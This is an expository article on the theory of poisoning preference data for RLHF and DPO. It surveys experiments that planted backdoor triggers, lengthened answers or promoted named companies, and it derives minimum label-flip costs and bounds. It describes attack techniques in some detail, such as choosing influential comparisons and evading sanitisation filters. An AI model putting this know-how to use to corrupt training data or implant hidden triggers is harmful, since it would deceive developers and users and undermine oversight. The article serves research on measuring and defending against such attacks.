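# The theory of data poisoning in RLHF and DPO: worst-case costs and provable defences

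## How do RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons, and what can a poisoner change?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts some of the examples that a machine-learning model learns from but leaves the training code alone. Language models face this risk late in training. After a model has learned to predict text, and usually to imitate a set of good answers as well, its developer tunes it on judgements about which of two answers is better. Those judgements shape much of how the model responds to users, and many come from people, companies or other models outside the developer's control.

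Experiments have shown that particular attacks on this stage work. Theorists instead try to find the least data that any attacker would have to corrupt, and the most harm that a given amount of corruption could do, whatever the attacker tries. To do this, they need an exact account of how training turns judgements into behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model that imitates the feedback, and optimising the language model to score well on the reward model (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced as a simpler alternative (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), trains the language model on the judgements without a separate reward model. Developers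 of open models still use DPO. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a whole stage of DPO training.

### From labels to a reward

A dataset consists of $N$ comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt $x$, two candidate answers $a$ and $b$, and a label $o$, which is $+1$ if the labeller prefers $a$ and $-1$ if they prefer $b$. Olmo 3's DPO dataset, for example, has 260,000 comparisons, based on the breakdown in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

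Both methods interpret the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

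RLHF fits a reward model, normally a neural network with a single number as its output, by choosing the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice this means minimising

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(o_i\,\big[r(x_i,a_i) - r(x_i,b_i)\big]\Big).$$

When the model ranks two answers by a wide margin, the comparison adds little to this sum if the labeller agrees with the ranking, and roughly the size of the margin if the labeller disagrees. For example, if the model favours $a$ by 3, a label that agrees adds about 0.05 and a label that disagrees adds about 3.05. A false label on a clear-cut pair therefore has a strong influence on the fit.

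### From the reward to a policy

The word "policy" here means the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to each prompt. The model before preference training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

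The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts probability on answers that the reference thought unlikely. Beta sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference. (Some papers write tau for the same quantity.)

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. To see why, take a single prompt and substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and the best it can do is vanish, which happens when $\pi = \pi^*$.

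The formula also shows how an error in the reward changes behaviour. Suppose two answers have the same reward and are equally likely under the reference model, and a poisoner raises the reward of one by 1. That answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other if beta is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if beta is 0.1.

For a language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. RLHF gets round this with reinforcement learning, which nudges the policy towards higher reward by sampling answers and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid the sum altogether. Solving the formula for the reward gives

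$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is an expression for the labeller's choices in terms of the policy. DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and again makes the observed labels as probable as it can:

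$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(o_i\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(b_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b_i \mid x_i)}\right]\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by beta times the log-ratio of the two policies. RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions, but in practice a poisoned label affects them differently. In DPO it changes the policy directly, while in RLHF it first distorts the reward model. How much of that distortion reaches the policy depends on a second training stage, which has its own optimiser and imperfections.

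### The linear setting

Hardly anyone can prove how a changed label changes the trained model when these formulas contain a full neural network. Theorists therefore fix a feature map $\phi(x,y)$, which turns each prompt and answer into a list of $d$ numbers, and train only one weight per number. For RLHF, this makes the reward linear, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. For DPO, it makes the policy log-linear, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$. Most papers also scale the features so that no feature vector is longer than 1.

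The central object is then the feature difference of a comparison, $v_i = \phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)$. In RLHF, the predicted chance that $a_i$ wins is $\sigma(w \cdot v_i)$. Suppose there are two features, politeness and length, and $a$ scores (0.6, 0.2) while $b$ scores (0.1, 0.5), so the feature difference is (0.5, −0.3). A model with weights (2, 1) computes $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, so the predicted chance that $a$ wins is $\sigma(0.7) \approx 67\%$.

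DPO reduces to the same calculation. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that the normalising sums in the log-linear policy cancel between the two answers. The quantity inside $\sigma$ then becomes $\beta(\theta \cdot v_i - c_i)$, where the constant $c_i$ measures how strongly the reference policy already favoured $a_i$. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the quantity is $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) \cdot v_i$.

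Both methods thus reduce to logistic regression, the standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are the feature differences and the outcomes are the labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) state this reduction in two propositions in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. The vector to estimate is $w^*$, the true reward weights, in RLHF and $\beta(\theta^* - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in DPO, where $\theta^*$ is the parameter vector of the best policy. Reversing a label replaces $v_i$ with $-v_i$, and adding a comparison adds a vector.

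Results built on this reduction rely on it to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues study how close a learner comes to the true weights, so they need the uncorrupted labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Studies of attack cost mostly concern where training ends up on a given dataset, so they need only assume that the victim minimises the logistic loss. The difference matters for data like Olmo 3's. In 125,000 of its comparisons, a fixed rule prefers the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, to the one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, so the labels lack the randomness that Bradley-Terry describes.

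The mathematical reason for such a drastic simplification is that the loss of logistic regression is convex, so it has no false valleys where training could get stuck. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has exactly one lowest point. The dataset alone then determines the trained weights, and the effect of a given change to the data is well defined. This breaks down outside the linear setting. In an appendix, an earlier paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), shows that for a general policy the push from a reversed label depends on the weights at that moment in training, and that the conditions the paper uses to locate the end point of training no longer guarantee it.

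This setup also somewhat resembles practice. Developers often build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with a single linear output, so the features are the activity of the network's final hidden layer and $d$ is its width, typically some thousands. $N$ is then many times larger than $d$. One of the first theoretical treatments, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), defines its features this way and holds them fixed to keep the analysis simple. A footnote acknowledges that in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model used as the example, training can adjust the features too. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) also keeps the features fixed in an experiment that fits a linear reward to features from BERT, an older language model, though its training data are numerical scores for single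 answers, not comparisons.

The case for log-linear policies is weaker. A real language model generates an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer depends on the model's weights in a much more complicated way than a single weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues offer their linear results as benchmarks for more general models, which seems right. An attack that needs few changes to the data in the linear setting may also threaten a real model, but defences proved in that setting have not yet been proved for real models.

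### The attacker

The most limited attacker is an annotator hired to label comparisons. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider this the most realistic case. Their annotator sees the prompt and both answers and can choose any label but cannot change the text. An attack that only reverses existing labels is called a label flip attack. Some annotation jobs give annotators more control. Casper and colleagues point to an Anthropic project in which evaluators held open-ended conversations with the model, which would let a malicious evaluator introduce prompts as well as labels.

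Someone who contributes to a preference dataset has wider powers, because they choose the prompt, the answers and the label. Adding new comparisons in this way is called injection. Developers share preference data. For example, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on Dolci-Think-DPO-7B, a dataset from the Olmo 3 project. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker even more power. It assumes that, for any vector the attacker chooses, they can find two answers whose feature difference equals it. This assumption favours the attacker, who would have to search for actual text that produces the vector and might not find it.

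Automated labelling changes who these people are. In another 125,000 of Olmo 3's comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing answers. With no human annotator to bribe, someone who wanted to flip these labels would have to tamper with the judge or the finished file.

Ordinary users fall between the annotator and the contributor. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who picks the prompts and votes on the replies but cannot write the replies. The user asks the model to toss a coin and give one statement on heads and another, false one on tails, then votes up the false statement whenever it appears. This lets the user inject comparisons, but only with answers that the model can be prompted to produce. User votes do reach training in at least one large product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025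 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become overly flattering. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and reported no attack.

To compare attacks, theorists give the attacker a budget of at most $K$ corrupted comparisons out of $N$. Results that concern a share of the labels usually call that share alpha. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, an attacker with an alpha of 1% controls 2,600 labels. A careless annotator could get the same number of labels wrong, but random mistakes push the weights in all directions and mostly weaken what the model learns, whereas an attacker can choose flips that all push the weights the same way.

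The attacker in these papers usually knows a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' flip attacks, the attacker has the feature map and the clean dataset. The attacker analysed by Nika and colleagues also knows the training method and the reference policy, and the one in Zhou and colleagues' work inspects every comparison before choosing which labels to corrupt. A contractor paid by the hour to label answers has no such knowledge. Assuming a knowledgeable attacker is sensible for guarantees, because a defence that works against an attacker who knows everything also works against one who knows less. But the assumption can make attacks look more alarming than they are in practice, since an attack that needs little corruption but requires the feature map may be out of reach for most people who would want to carry it out. The defender, by contrast, gets very little information. In Yang and colleagues'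 later paper on robust DPO, the defender has only the possibly corrupted dataset and an upper limit on $K$.

Most of the theory on attack costs assumes that the attacker has a target policy, a complete specification of how the poisoned model should behave. The attacker succeeds if training produces a policy within some small distance of the target. The minimum attack cost is the smallest number of flipped or injected comparisons that makes this possible. Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone lead to the same policy, so Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker aim at any reward in that family, which can only make the job easier. Some targets are unreachable however many comparisons the attacker flips or injects, because the victim's model cannot represent them.

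An attacker may instead want to make the model worse in general. The natural measure of this damage is the gap in true reward between the trained policy and a good policy that training on clean data could have produced. The question is how large an adversary with a given alpha can make that gap.

A third kind of attacker wants the model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Casper and colleagues describe how an annotator could do this by preferring harmful answers whenever the phrase appears. Rando and Tramèr built such an attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), with a secret trigger meant to unlock harmful answers to any request. Formally, this is another target policy, which agrees with the honest policy except on prompts with the trigger. But in the linear setting such a policy exists only if the fixed features reflect the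 trigger, so the linear theorems may not cover backdoors that a network could learn by changing its features.

### Upper and lower bounds

Nearly all of the theorems bound the minimum attack cost from above and below instead of giving it exactly. Suppose a family moving house wants to know the fewest trips a van must make. If a friend once moved the same furniture in nine trips, nine is an upper bound on the minimum. If the furniture fills 60 cubic metres and the van holds 10, the move takes at least six trips however well they pack, so six is a lower bound. The minimum is therefore between six and nine. A better packing could reduce the upper bound, and a better argument, perhaps that the piano has to travel alone, could raise the lower bound. A lower bound of one trip would also be correct, but too weak to be useful.

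Any successful poisoning attack gives an upper bound on the minimum number of changes an attacker needs. If 500 label flips install the target policy, the minimum is at most 500 flips. A lower bound must hold for every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Yang and colleagues derive the simplest lower bound for label flips from the fact that the attacker must shift the training signal by a certain amount and each flip can shift it by only a limited amount.

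When the attacker's budget is fixed and the harm is unknown, attacks and proofs swap roles. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, and a proof about a training method gives an upper bound. A defender wants a high lower bound on the budget an attacker needs, or a low upper bound on the harm.

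## What have attack experiments shown, and why can they not reveal the worst case?

Since 2023, researchers have successfully attacked both RLHF and DPO by poisoning preference data, with a range of goals. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs users money when a provider charges by the token. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr aimed to create a trigger that unlocks harmful answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected comparisons to make the model praise or disparage a named company or cause without a trigger. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same backdoor attacks on 22 models. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied how much an attacker gains by choosing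 carefully which comparisons to corrupt.

The table gives the set-ups. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. Best-of-N is a simpler substitute in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the chosen answers.

| Study | Models and training | Comparisons | Share corrupted |
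|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF (330,000) | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, PPO | Anthropic harmlessness data (42,500) | 0.5% to 10% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, best-of-N | Stanford Human Preferences (349,000); Anthropic helpfulness data (44,000) | 1%; 4.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models from 0.5B to 32B, DPO | Anthropic HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback | 3%; 5% |
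| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, all 7B, DPO | Anthropic harmlessness data (42,500) | 0.1% to 5% with a trigger |

### The early results

Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, picks preference labels whose flipping should teach the model to give longer answers and little else. After they flipped 5% of the labels, LLaMA-7B gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned copy on 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, among pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the average reached only 74. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to nearly 14%, compared with 9.9% for the chosen flips.

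Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model is easy to corrupt and the policy is much harder. Corrupting 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, lowered the 7B reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to about 42%. But the policy acquired the backdoor only when they corrupted about 5% of the data, at both model sizes. Corrupting 3% was enough if the attack targeted a single harmful topic or the policy trained on the data twice. They suspect that RLHF tolerates poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators.

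In *Best-of-Venom*, the attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds of training, at least 10% of answers mentioned the target with the intended sentiment and the proportion was rising. Many attacks far exceeded that threshold. On the Anthropic data, at least 95% of answers mentioned the target favourably for all six targets. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases their proportion stayed at 3% or less.

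In PoisonBench, the effect of poisoning varied widely between models. When Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the comparisons to promote a company or a political topic, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. In attacks meant to degrade particular qualities of the answers, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an independent reward model's scale, and honesty by at most 12. Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% in three models, and found that equal increases in the share multiplied the mention rate by roughly equal factors.

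The best-known figure in this literature comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who report that an attacker can poison DPO by corrupting 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for RLHF with PPO. This gap reflects the attacker's skill and information at least as much as the training method. To reach 0.5%, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a DPO model on clean data and used it to rank the comparisons by their influence. When they chose comparisons at random instead, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. The 4% figure for PPO refers to work by Rando and Tramèr, who report around 5% themselves and mostly corrupted comparisons at random. They also tried corrupting only the most harmful conversations, but this made little difference to the reward model.

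The 0.5% figure also holds best for one model, Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of that model's triggered answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.42 with 0.5% of carefully chosen poison and 3.43 with 4% of random poison. On Mistral and Gemma, a clean reward model judged that 0.5% of chosen poison did only about half the damage of 4% of random poison, though 1% roughly matched or exceeded it. The attacker also needs to know which model is being trained, because the most influential comparisons differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Without a trigger, the attack required far more poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to choose and flip 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

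### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning on a set of good answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can poison both stages. When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, a clean round of DPO or PPO afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Under PPO, corrupting 5% of the reward model's comparisons also had almost no effect by itself. But the two attacks together worked on the larger models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. Clean preference training had left the backdoor dormant, and a poisoned reward model could reactivate it.

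This affects how to interpret Rando and Tramèr's 5%, because they also left poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. They did so for simplicity, and they state that their attack works without those examples. The two papers use different models and PPO set-ups, so it is hard to say why their results differ on this point.

With DPO, the effects of the two kinds of poison added up. On Qwen3 1.7B, flipping 1.5% of the comparisons at random gave the backdoor a success rate of 92.8%. Flipping 1% of the comparisons and poisoning 0.5% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests (about 22 of 4,500) gave 100%.

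*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports another DPO experiment, with more mixed results. A backdoor in 10% of the comparisons was meant to make the model speak negatively about AI. Poisoned training raised the attack's success rate on new prompts in both models tested, but the preference the models learned from the training pairs carried over only partially to the answers they wrote themselves. Someone who had seen only this experiment might underestimate what poisoned comparisons can do under DPO.

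### A fixed share or a fixed number?

All these studies measure the attacker's effort as a share of the data, but the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more. If so, collecting more comparisons may not make attacks harder. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and added documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

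Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test preference data, and nobody appears to have published a replication that does. They also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, survives all later training.

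For preference data, it would matter a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned comparisons or on their number. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, 5% is 13,000 comparisons, whereas 250 comparisons would be about 0.1%. The experiments described above mostly cannot separate the two hypotheses, because they vary the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number rises with it. The one hint comes from Rando and Tramèr, who infer that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy is trained on. When they ran PPO twice over data with 3% poison, the policy was trained on more poisoned prompts in total than in a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. This is thin evidence, because the second pass only repeats the prompts of the first.

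More clean data may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists from a model without that instruction, the model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. This was again supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to comparisons, but it means that a researcher who tests a poisoned dataset by itself can badly underestimate its effect.

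### What a failed attack leaves open

Rando and Tramèr succeeded by corrupting roughly 2,100 comparisons, so that number is an upper bound on the minimum an attacker needs for their model, data, training recipe and goal. They failed with 1,700, but this doesn't show that the minimum is above 1,700, because the failure concerns one random selection of comparisons. A better selection of 1,700, or of 300, might have worked.

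Showing by experiment that no attacker could succeed with 212 label flips in that dataset would require trying every possible set of 212 comparisons, and the number of such sets has 579 digits. The search is even less feasible when the attacker can inject comparisons, because the attacker can also write the text.

Experiments have already shown that changing an attack can make it much more harmful. On Llama 2 7B, poisoning 0.5% of the data at random had little effect, but 0.5% of well-chosen poison did as much harm as eight times as much random poison, by GPT-4's ratings. Fu and colleagues' standard trigger raised mentions of Tesla in Llama-3-8b by less than 6 percentage points, while a different trigger raised them by 97 points. Even a successful attack may use more poison than it needs, since Kusaka and colleagues show that an attacker can sometimes get the same result with fewer label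 flips.

Similarly, even if a defence stops every attack its designers tried, the minimum cost of defeating it could still be tiny. The standard example is data sanitisation, in which the developer filters out training examples that look anomalous. These filters stopped attacks that took no account of them, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) showed that attacks designed to evade them could succeed.

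Their work concerned classifiers, but there is little reason to be more confident about preference data. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters from image classification on their poisoned comparisons. The filters missed much of the poison, although nobody had designed the attacks to evade them. One filter removed the 10% of comparisons that the trained model fitted most easily. It caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had chosen comparisons by influence, but did poorly when the attacker had chosen them at random. An attacker who knew that a developer used this filter could choose comparisons to evade it. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a variant of DPO that allows for randomly mistaken labels. On Llama-2-7b it reduced the average damage score only from 30.0 to 28.6. This is perhaps unsurprising, because deliberate flips aren't random mistakes.

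Sanderson and colleagues' experiment could lead a developer into a subtler version of the same error. A developer who fine-tuned on suspect data, ran clean DPO and then tested for the backdoor would find nothing, and might conclude that clean preference training removes backdoors. But the test would find nothing only because the attacker had stopped after poisoning the fine-tuning data.

A lower bound therefore has to come from an argument that covers all possible attacks. Nika and colleagues pose the question this way when they ask how many comparisons an attacker needs to enforce a target policy. The answer doesn't depend on which attacks experimenters thought to try.

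### What a theorem leaves open

Experimenters can fairly reply that a theorem covers every attack only within its mathematical model, which nobody deploys. Yang and colleagues analyse label flips for log-linear policies. A network that changes its features during training may be vulnerable to attacks that need fewer flips, which their analysis doesn't consider. The reference policy may also be compromised already. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, it carried a working backdoor when DPO began, so a minimum number of flips calculated for a clean reference policy would not apply.

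The idealised models agree with some experimental results. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison when beta was smaller, as the exact solution for the RLHF policy would suggest. A linear model also partly explains the strange result about clean data. Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the regression cannot separate their effects, and the penalty puts most of the weight for German on the task. Adding clean examples, which have the task without the name or the German, shifts that weight to the name. Clarke and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and they found it after seeing the results.

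A harder test would try to beat a proven lower bound on a real language model. Suppose someone proves that an attacker needs at least 500 flips to reach a particular target on a particular dataset, and an experimenter then reaches that target on a real model with 300. Even if the proof is correct, at least one of its assumptions is false for that model, and a developer who had relied on the bound would have been overconfident.

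## How few label flips can install a chosen reward model?

In November 2025, Kusaka and colleagues showed that in the linear setting an attacker can use standard software to find a label flip attack that needs the fewest flips, or close to the fewest. As far as they know, theirs was the first theoretical analysis of the minimum number of flips such attacks require. The attacker chooses a target reward, either a hand-made one or the one an existing attack would produce, and wants the victim to train exactly that reward. The problem is tractable because a dataset's $N$ labels affect a linear reward model only through $d$ numbers.

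### Different labels, same reward

Let $p_i$ be the share of labels on comparison $i$ that favour the first answer. With one label per comparison, $p_i$ is 1 or 0. With several annotators, it can be a fraction. The loss for a linear reward is then

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p_i \log\sigma(w\cdot v_i) + (1-p_i)\log\sigma(-w\cdot v_i)\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{w\cdot v_i}\big) \;-\; w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i v_i .$$

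The second form follows from the identity $\log\sigma(t)-\log\sigma(-t)=t$. Its first sum contains no labels, so the labels enter only through $\sum p_i v_i$. With one label per comparison, this is the sum of the feature differences $v_i$ over the comparisons that the first answer won. Stanford University's lecture notes *Models for binary outcomes* write logistic regression the same way and call such a sum a sufficient statistic.

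If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature differences, this sum is $Vp$. Two label vectors $p$ and $q$ with $Vp = Vq$ give the same loss for every choice of weights, so they train the same reward. This remains true if the developer adds a penalty on large weights. It also holds if training stops early, provided that each step uses the whole dataset. Conversely, if $p$ and $q$ train the same finite weights $w$, then $Vp = Vq$. The gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum, so $V\sigma(V^{\top}w)$ equals both $Vp$ and $Vq$, where $\sigma$ is applied to each entry.

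Log-linear DPO follows the same rule. The constants $c_i$ from the reference policy affect the trained weights, but the labels affect those weights only through $Vp$, so two label vectors with the same $Vp$ produce the same policy.

Kusaka and colleagues also assume that every feature difference that could arise in use is a linear combination of those in the training data. Otherwise the labels would not fully determine the reward. The assumption holds whenever the $d$ rows of $V$ are linearly independent, as they were for all the language-model features that Kusaka and colleagues used.

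### The cheapest attack

Suppose length is the only feature, and in four comparisons the first answer is longer by 1, 1, 1 and 3 units. The annotators preferred the first answer every time, so $Vp = 1+1+1+3 = 6$. An attacker wants the reward to ignore length, so the target weight is 0. With that weight, the first answer wins each comparison with probability $\tfrac12$, so the attacker needs labels that reduce the sum to $\tfrac12 \times 6 = 3$.

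Flipping the first three labels leaves only the fourth comparison in the sum, and flipping only the fourth leaves the other three. The sum is 3 in both cases. Both attacks result in a trained weight of 0, but the first needs three flips and the second needs only one. In RLHF, a reward that is zero everywhere leads back to the reference policy, so a single flip cancels the preference training.

The clean labels in this example have no finite best weight, because every positive weight ranks all four comparisons correctly and a larger weight always fits better. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) explains that logistic regression has finite best weights only if the labels overlap, meaning that any choice of weights gets at least one example wrong. After either attack the labels overlap, and 0 is the only best weight.

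For a general dataset, let $q$ be any label vector that trains the target reward, such as the output of an existing attack, and let $z$ be the change that the attacker makes to $p$. Theorem 1 states that the cheapest attack solves

$$\min_{z}\ \|z\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad Vz = V(q-p), \qquad -p \le z \le 1-p .$$

The equation ensures that training on the new labels produces the target reward, and the inequalities keep every entry of $p+z$ between 0 and 1. Any norm of $z$ can measure the size of the attack. The natural choice is $\|z\|_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, which counts flips. The problem is convex for any norm, and with $\|z\|_1$ it is a linear program, a type of problem industry has solved at large scale for decades. Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to datasets of up to 160,800 comparisons with several thousand features.

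In the linear program, the attacker can change a label by a fraction. If every change must be a whole flip, finding the attack with the fewest flips becomes much harder.

### Bounds on the cost

The program gives a number for one dataset and one target. To see what that number depends on, Kusaka and colleagues bound it from both sides. The key quantity is the part of the change $q-p$ that actually affects training. In symbols it is

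$$u = V^{+}V\,(q-p),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $V$, and the matrix $V^{+}V$ projects a list of $N$ label changes onto the space spanned by the rows of $V$. What the projection removes is a combination of label changes whose effects cancel exactly.

Theorem 2 gives the lower bound. When cost counts flips, it is

$$\text{minimum cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\|u\|_2^2}{\|u\|_\infty},$$

the sum of the squared entries of $u$ divided by its largest entry in absolute value. Kusaka and colleagues derive it from the dual of the program, but there is a shorter route. Every successful attack $z$ has the same projection $u$, so the product $u\cdot z$ always equals $\|u\|_2^2$. That product also can't exceed the largest entry of $u$ times the total number of flips. Dividing gives the bound.

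In the example, the attack on the first three labels has $q-p = (-1,-1,-1,0)$. Projecting it onto the row $(1,1,1,3)$ gives $u = (-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac34)$. The squares of its entries add up to $\tfrac34$ and the largest absolute value is $\tfrac34$, so the lower bound is 1. One flip is enough, so the bound is exact here.

The upper bound, Theorem 3, starts from the observation that $u$ itself satisfies the equation in the program. If $p+u$ also stays between 0 and 1, it is a valid attack and its cost is an upper bound. In the example $p+u$ is $(0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25)$, which is allowed, at a cost of 1.5. If some entries of $p+u$ fall outside the range, Kusaka and colleagues mix $u$ with the original attack until all of them fit. Let $e$ be the largest distance by which an entry of $p+u$ overshoots, and $s$ the smallest distance between an entry of $q$ and the nearer end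 of the range. Then

$$\text{minimum cost} \;\le\; \min\left\{\left\|\frac{s\,u + e\,(q-p)}{s+e}\right\|_1,\ \|q-p\|_1\right\}.$$

This bound is much less informative than the lower bound in the most important case, where $q$ consists of ordinary labels, each 0 or 1. Then $s$ is zero and, unless $u$ happens to fit, the formula gives the number of flips in the original attack, which the attacker already knew. The bound is more informative when the attacker starts from a reward and sets $q$ to the probabilities it predicts, because these lie strictly between 0 and 1.

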